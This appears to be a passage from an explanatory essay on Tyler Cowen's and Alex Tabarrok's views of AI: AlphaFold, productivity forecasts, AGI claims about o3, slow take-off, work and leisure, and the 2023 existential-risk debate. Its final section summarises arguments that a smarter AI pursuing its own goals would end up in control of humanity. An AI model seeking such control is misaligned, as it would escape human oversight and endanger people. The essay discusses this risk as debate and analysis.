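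Web searches for the blog's name with "AlphaFold", "DeepMind" or "protein folding" return nothing by Tabarrok. His posts on Marginal Revolution (2020) from 8 to 10 December were about vaccines, and he was urging governments to buy far more of them. At the end of the month he listed the year's most popular posts for Marginal Revolution (2020), and none that he named was about AI. The list reflects readers' interests more than his, since the post with the most views was about UFOs. These sources don't show what either author wrote about AlphaFold's first win in 2018 or about the database in July 2021.

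### Why an economist would care about protein shapes

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that progress in rich countries had slowed since about the 1970s because they had used up their easiest gains. He gave cars as an example in the Faster, Please! interview *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation*. Powerful machines and fossil fuels gave almost everyone a car, but later improvements to cars changed life much less. He had expected the stagnation to end within twenty years of the book, once people reorganised their institutions around the internet.

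Cowen and Ben Southwood asked in a 2019 paper whether science itself was slowing down. They surveyed measures such as productivity, patents, crop yields and life expectancy, and concluded that it was. Some of their best evidence came from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who treated progress as the product of two things:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

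Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. By 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace, so research productivity had fallen to one eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of almost 7 per cent a year. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

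Chips still improved as fast as ever in those years, but this took more and more research effort. The finding is worrying only if countries cannot keep adding researchers. A program such as AlphaFold could help in that case, because it adds research effort without adding people. How much it helps depends on what else the research involves. If working out a structure takes six months of a twelve-year drug project, doing it instantly saves only about 4 per cent of the time.

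### Was the stagnation ending?

Cowen published *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020) on Marginal Revolution shortly before the AlphaFold news. The post opens with a tweet by Nabeel Qureshi that lists hopeful signs, including GPT-3. Cowen added cheap solar power, remote work and Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. He wrote that his own forecast that the stagnation would end by about 2031 was "no longer looking so absurd".

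He gave his own list in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020). Two of its twelve main items, GPT-3 and DeepMind's work on proteins, are AI. The others include mRNA vaccines, a malaria vaccine, solar power, batteries and space exploration. He thought the stagnation was "almost certainly" over in biomedicine but was less sure about the rest of the economy, where people might become complacent again after the pandemic. The specialisation and bureaucracy that he and Southwood had blamed for slowing science were mostly still there. But he expected the medical advances to lead to more, partly because many of them seemed to depend on new forms of computing and new uses of AI.

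Computing was also the theme of his year-end Bloomberg column, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *Despite everything, 2020 was a very good year for science* (2020). He put vaccines first and gave AlphaFold two sentences, calling it a breakthrough that "may lead to the easier discovery of new pharmaceuticals". He was more struck by cheap access to enormous computing power, which he thought had contributed to many of the year's advances, and by how Moderna had designed the mRNA for its vaccine in two days. He linked to the column on Marginal Revolution (2020) with the words "Hail computation!" In December he evidently saw AI as part of a wider boom in computing, and gave it less prominence than in July, when he ranked GPT-3 with the pandemic and the election.

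Many other writers were hopeful that winter. The Week's *Is the great stagnation over?* began its case for a new Roaring Twenties with AlphaFold. The Economist's *Why a dawn of technological optimism is breaking* grouped it with GPT-3 and the new vaccines. Caleb Watney of the Progressive Policy Institute took up Cowen's November post and argued that innovation was at last spreading from software to the physical world. But one speaker on a panel with Cowen, reported in Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?*, observed that replacing fossil fuels with solar power might prevent a catastrophe without making anyone feel richer.

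#### Cowen's productivity forecast

Cowen proposed a test, total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more capital and labour don't explain. Capital usually gets a weight of about one third and labour two thirds:

productivity growth = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × labour growth

If output and capital both grow by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1.5 per cent, productivity grows by 1 per cent. Cowen thought it "entirely possible" that productivity growth in 2021 would be 5 per cent or more, the highest ever, and that the next two years would also be very strong. According to the investor Torenberg in *Escaping the Great Stagnation*, productivity in American private business outside farming grew by 3.2 per cent in 2021, the most since 1983. Part of that growth was a rebound from the pandemic year, and productivity fell in 2022.

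The forecast was therefore too high, though Cowen had warned that when vaccines let people return to work, the statistics would record the gain as more hours of labour, not as a result of the science behind the vaccines. He was right about the statistics, but this caveat makes his forecast hard to refute, because any shortfall could be attributed to the way such gains are recorded. A rebound from lockdowns would also have shown very little about AI.

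### AlphaFold's effects so far

AlphaFold was bound to take longer to show up in such figures. *AI Advances Mapping of Human Proteome* (2021), published by the NESS, a society of scientific sceptics, compared it with the mapping of the human genome in 2003. It called the promises of quick cures made then "not necessarily wrong, just premature", because basic science often comes decades before treatments. The direct gain would also be small. If drug research accounted for 0.4 per cent of the economy and AlphaFold made all of it a tenth more productive, the whole economy would see a one-off gain of 0.04 per cent. Larger benefits would have to come from new medicines, and productivity statistics would hardly register the benefit if those medicines let retired people live longer.

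The effects on research are easier to see. Kahn reported that scientists had used AlphaFold to model all the proteins of the nuclear pore complex, the huge gateway into a cell's nucleus, years before even members of the AlphaFold team had thought it possible. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Predicted shapes help with experimental work because they give crystallographers a good first guess for interpreting X-ray data. Cowen had described this sort of partnership between people and machines in *Average Is Over*. The 40 per cent figure probably overstates AlphaFold's contribution, because ambitious laboratories are likely to adopt new tools early and would have produced more anyway.

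It is too soon to judge Cowen's hope for easier drug discovery by counting approved drugs. Drugs usually take ten years or more to reach patients, so most projects that began when the database opened would still be unfinished in 2026. DeepMind has worked on some of the gaps that specialists pointed out in 2020, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. According to *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical history by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, Google has since split up the AlphaFold team, and some of its members have gone to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to design drugs. The obstacle Lowe described remains, because a drug that fits its protein perfectly can still fail in patients.

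## What Cowen and Tabarrok said after ChatGPT

Cowen wrote about AI much more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He came to believe the technology was about as good as its admirers claimed, and that it would make the economy grow only slightly faster. Tabarrok wrote mostly about how AI would affect work.

### Whether AGI had arrived

In July 2020 Cowen did not address the reader's claim that GPT-3 was an early form of AGI. By March 2024 he thought the concept of AGI was harmful. William Benzon, who had commented at length on the reader's email, quotes Cowen's post of 6 March 2024 in New Savanna's *Correcting Cowen’s misleading presentation large language models* (2026). Cowen wrote that people who fear AI will be reluctant to admit that AGI has arrived, because it has not brought doom, and that so will sceptics like the psychologist Gary Marcus, because they have disparaged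 the models for years. A person's stance on AGI therefore reveals more about temperament than about the technology. Cowen has a stake as well, since someone who expects AI to change the world slowly has little to lose by declaring AGI early.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. "I think it is AGI, seriously", Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). His test was to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter he had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and did not expect share prices to move much, because AGI "is not much of a social event per se". In a follow-up, which Benzon quotes in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He acknowledged that simple questions could still trick it,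 and he didn't mind if other people chose not to call it AGI.

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus (2025) called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentions sceptical scientists. Marcus's view was supported by o3's score of about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people solve far more often. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, took a middle position and called the new models "Jagged AGI". He meant that they were superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work, but so unreliable at others that it takes an expert to know which is which.

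Much of the quarrel was about definitions. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025) reports that Cowen said in an interview that July that AGI had arrived by the original definition, a system that passes the Turing test and matches human experts at intellectual tasks. This is close to the definition his reader had used in 2020. OpenAI's charter defines AGI more strictly, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The o3 model did not meet that definition, and Cowen didn't claim that it had. Looking back on the year for Conversations with Tyler (2025), he said that he had used the term AGI "maybe tongue-in-cheek, but I also meant it", and that o3 could not do every job.

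Cowen has revised his older claims less than his view of AGI. When he reposted parts of his GPT-3 column on Marginal Revolution in March 2025, he kept his claim that the model was generally good at common sense and did not comment on how the column had held up.

### Language models and the methods of economics

In March 2026 Cowen announced a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, which considers what the success of AI means for economics. The marginal revolution, from which the blog takes its name, was the shift in the 1870s when economists began to explain prices by the value of one more unit. Water is vital, but another glass is worth almost nothing to someone with a running tap, while another diamond is worth a lot. In the last chapter Cowen asks why this way of thinking will dwindle and what will replace it. Benzon read the chapter as a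 lament that economists' intuitions no longer work, and titled his first response on New Savanna *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026).

As his main evidence, Cowen wrote that the builders of language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers and still produced far better models of language and reasoning than almost anyone expected. He also cited chess, where engines such as Stockfish normally look ahead through possible sequences of moves. In 2024 Google DeepMind instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 15 billion positions that Stockfish had graded. Without looking ahead, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which was competitive with the top humans but below Stockfish. Economists might likewise get better answers from huge models than from their own intuitions.

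The chess example is weaker than it looks. The network could do without search and built-in chess knowledge only because it learned from Stockfish's grades of those positions, which Stockfish had produced with a great deal of search and rules of thumb that people had built into it.

In June 2026, Benzon objected mainly to the word "model". An economist's model sets out what causes what, whereas a language model turns an input into an output by a process that is largely a mystery. He quoted the late computational linguist Martin Kay: "We have purchased performance at the cost of ignorance". Benzon also thought that Cowen had the history wrong. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that you shall know a word by the company it keeps, and from the late 1960s the computer scientist Gerard Salton represented documents and queries as lists of numbers that a machine could compare. Language models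 descend from that work, so their builders drew on one tradition in linguistics while ignoring others.

Cowen's analogy is convincing for forecasting but much less so for evaluating new policies. A central bank can use a model it doesn't understand to forecast next month's inflation, as long as the forecasts are good. But a government considering a tax that nobody has tried needs to know what causes what, because past data may contain nothing like it.

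### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, explained how AI could be as capable as he believed and still change the economy gradually. He began with the sectors that improve slowly. When factories become more productive and string quartets do not, wages rise for both, so concerts become relatively expensive and tend to take a larger share of spending. Economists call this cost disease. Suppose that AI lets a third of the economy grow by 5 per cent a year while the rest grows by 1 per cent:

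⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 1% ≈ 2.3%

As the fast part gets cheaper, its share of spending might fall to a fifth. Total growth would then be only 1.8 per cent, although neither part had slowed. Cowen counted much of government among the slow sectors. He told someone who worked in AI that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would settle the matter.

Bottlenecks have a similar effect within an industry. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, Cowen argued, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. (Trials in patients, where most drugs fail, are probably the tighter limit.) Energy shortages and employees who hate AI can also cause delays. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

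An extreme case is the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Every step has to go right, so the chances multiply:

chance of success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten steps each go right 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. If AI then does nine steps perfectly and a person does the tenth, the rate rises to 90 per cent, and a smarter AI cannot raise it further. Cowen concluded that when AI has to work with people, much of its extra intelligence will go to waste. He did not dwell on the jump from 35 to 90 per cent, which would be an enormous gain for any business.

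He also appealed to history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and though he expected AI to be quicker, American growth has seldom been far from 2 per cent for long. His own figure was that AI would add half a percentage point a year, which he called "very much a guess". TBPN Digest gives it as half a point per quarter, but his own post has it per year. So does the description of a talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), where growth goes from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent. Over thirty years the difference compounds:

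1.025³⁰ ÷ 1.02³⁰ ≈ 2.10 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 1.16

The economy would end up about 16 per cent larger than without AI. After one year it would be only half a per cent larger, a difference that ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide. Cowen has become more cautious about growth as AI has improved. In late 2020, when GPT-3 was the best language model available, he thought it entirely possible that productivity would grow by 5 per cent or more in a single year.

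### The case for much faster growth

If AI could do any job, people would no longer be the bottleneck. Cunningham (2026) concluded that with AI of that kind "things would go bananas", and named Cowen among the smart people who appear to disagree. The standard economic argument starts from machines. A country that keeps adding machines without adding workers gets less and less from each new one. If the machines can do the workers' jobs too, returns need not fall, and growth depends on how much people reinvest:

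growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear and tear

Suppose people invest 30 per cent of output, a year's output is worth half the capital stock, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 10 per cent a year and is about 17 times as large after thirty years. AI could also do research, so research effort would no longer depend on how many scientists a country can train.

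In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered the point about slow adoption by arguing that AGI could do the work of adoption itself. A company could sign a contract one day, and the next day the AI would start fitting itself into the company's systems and planning how to train the staff. He considered regulation a much better reason to expect delay, but said it had set back even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that some jobs need no government approval.

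Cowen's appeal to steady growth is weaker over a longer period. The 2 per cent figure fits growth in American output per person since about 1870. Before the Industrial Revolution, growth was close to zero almost everywhere, so a new set of technologies has raised the rate before.

Cunningham suspected that part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI, and Cowen's posts support this. Cowen applied the term to o3, which still needed people to direct and check it, so its arrival was unsurprisingly not much of a social event. His O-ring argument assumes that people remain involved in this way, though he made an exception for specialised calculations that a machine does alone. The underlying disagreement is about how long most work will need a person somewhere in the process.

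The evidence so far comes from AI that does need one. Cowen's podcast released 36 episodes in 2025 instead of the scheduled 24, which he said was possible because language models sped up his preparation. But he still spent four or five months preparing for a single conversation about Buddhism. In a 2025 experiment, the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. TBPN Digest reports that Cowen dismissed the experiment for having only 16 data points, but 16 was the number of programmers, and they completed 246 tasks between them. The result fit his theory, because the programmers spent much of their time prompting the AI and checking its work, though the tools have improved a great deal since then.

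Cowen also argued that investors know about AI and are not pricing in a rapid transformation. In July 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, but most other shares traded at roughly normal multiples of earnings. These prices are reasonable evidence of what investors expected, although investors can be wrong. On 1 September 2026 he linked on Marginal Revolution to news that the AI market was "still growing rapidly", including annualised revenue of $1 billion from advertisements in ChatGPT. That revenue is about 0.003 per cent of American output. Companies spend far more on data centres, but that spending raises output during construction whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive.

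### Tabarrok on work and leisure

Tabarrok began from a piece of arithmetic in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). An unemployment rate of 40 per cent sounds catastrophic and a three-day week sounds wonderful, but they involve the same amount of work:

60% of people × 5 days = 100% of people × 3 days

The difference lies in who does the work and who gets the income, and Tabarrok thought governments have more control over this than over what AI can do. For example, they could declare an "AI dividend" of extra holidays. He pointed out that American working hours had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. Because childhood and retirement also grew longer, the share of their lives that people spend working fell from about 30 per cent to 10 per cent.

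The comparison is weakest on speed. A fall of 40 per cent over about 155 years is roughly a third of a per cent a year. If AI did the same in ten years, hours would have to fall by 5 per cent a year, and hourly pay would have to rise by two thirds over the decade for people to keep their incomes. Tabarrok's answer, which he gave to Lichtenberg (2026) in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, is that the transition might be bumpy but would be slower than "the doomsters" think. He also said that so far AI had only increased the number of jobs. Total employment can't establish that, since it would rise in a growing economy even if AI were destroying some jobs.

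Employers may not give workers the free time, either. One technology chief told Lichtenberg that he could now do eight hours of work in two, and could get twenty hours' worth done. A Boston Consulting Group study found that people who constantly supervise several AI tools report more mental fatigue, the kind of human bottleneck Cowen describes.

Both economists expect a gradual transition without mass unemployment. Cowen emphasises disorientation and lost status, and in the talk Benzon posted he expected some high-status winners of the old world to end up worse off. Tabarrok emphasises that AI will make many people more productive, including less skilled people, which fits his earlier view that its benefits would spread as smartphones had. He is also more hopeful than Cowen about medicine. He cited research by the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel that values a complete cure for cancer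 at $50 trillion, and thought an AI breakthrough in medicine quite realistic. By "doomsters" he meant people who expect jobs to vanish quickly. He did not discuss human extinction, so Cowen's arguments about it are not evidence of Tabarrok's view.

### The argument over existential risk

In 2020 Cowen had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover with a joke about Skynet, and he still treated the subject lightly in a December 2022 talk. In the talk, which Benzon excerpted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), Cowen found it an interesting historical question why effective altruists, who were known for fighting malaria, had come to worry that AI might "pulp us into paperclips".

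Cowen gave a full argument in March 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology, and that AI would end the technological calm. He argued that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He added that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a complicated new world would hold together.

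Cowen did not think such uncertainty was a reason to slow down, because the old stability was ending anyway and a pause might let China take the lead. "We should take the plunge", he wrote. But he supported alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and had paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but this would not make the danger 1 per cent, since anyone can lengthen the list by dividing the harmless possibilities more finely. He also found history inconclusive, because although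 no major invention has wiped out humanity, by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent and asked what Cowen's number was.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that extinction was one specific scenario among many. He expected that anything more intelligent and much faster than people would end up in control by default, and that most of the futures it might create would be terrible for us. He thought one could predict this without knowing the details. When people first used fire, nobody could have foreseen modern cities, but one might have guessed that humans would come to dominate the other animals.

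Alexander and Mowshowitz are right that ignorance of the details does not make a whole class of outcomes unlikely, but neither shows that the danger is high. Alexander's 33 per cent is a personal estimate, and Mowshowitz's argument depends on people building machines that pursue their own goals and then failing to control them. Cowen's better point is that standing still was never an option, but that doesn't mean full speed is best. Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejected both shutting AI down and just going for it. He proposed an Operation Warp Speed for alignment, named after the vaccine programme that Cowen had praised in 2020.

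Cowen's agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with his growth forecast. If nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, nobody can know that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth for decades. He called the figure a guess, which lessens the problem, but he used it to argue against people who expected far more.

Cowen has since put the burden of proof on the people who worry about AI risk. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) repeats the programme's summary of his view, which was that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state power over an uncertain risk. In his review of 2025, he said that neither market prices nor most expert forecasters supported them. Prices are weaker evidence about extinction than about growth, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. He also wanted the worriers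 to publish peer-reviewed papers as well as online essays, since peer review had helped climate scientists sort strong claims from weak ones. The request is fair, but odd from someone who had written that arguing about such futures creates an "illusion of predictability". He had offered to referee some of the papers for free, and said he was still waiting to be asked.
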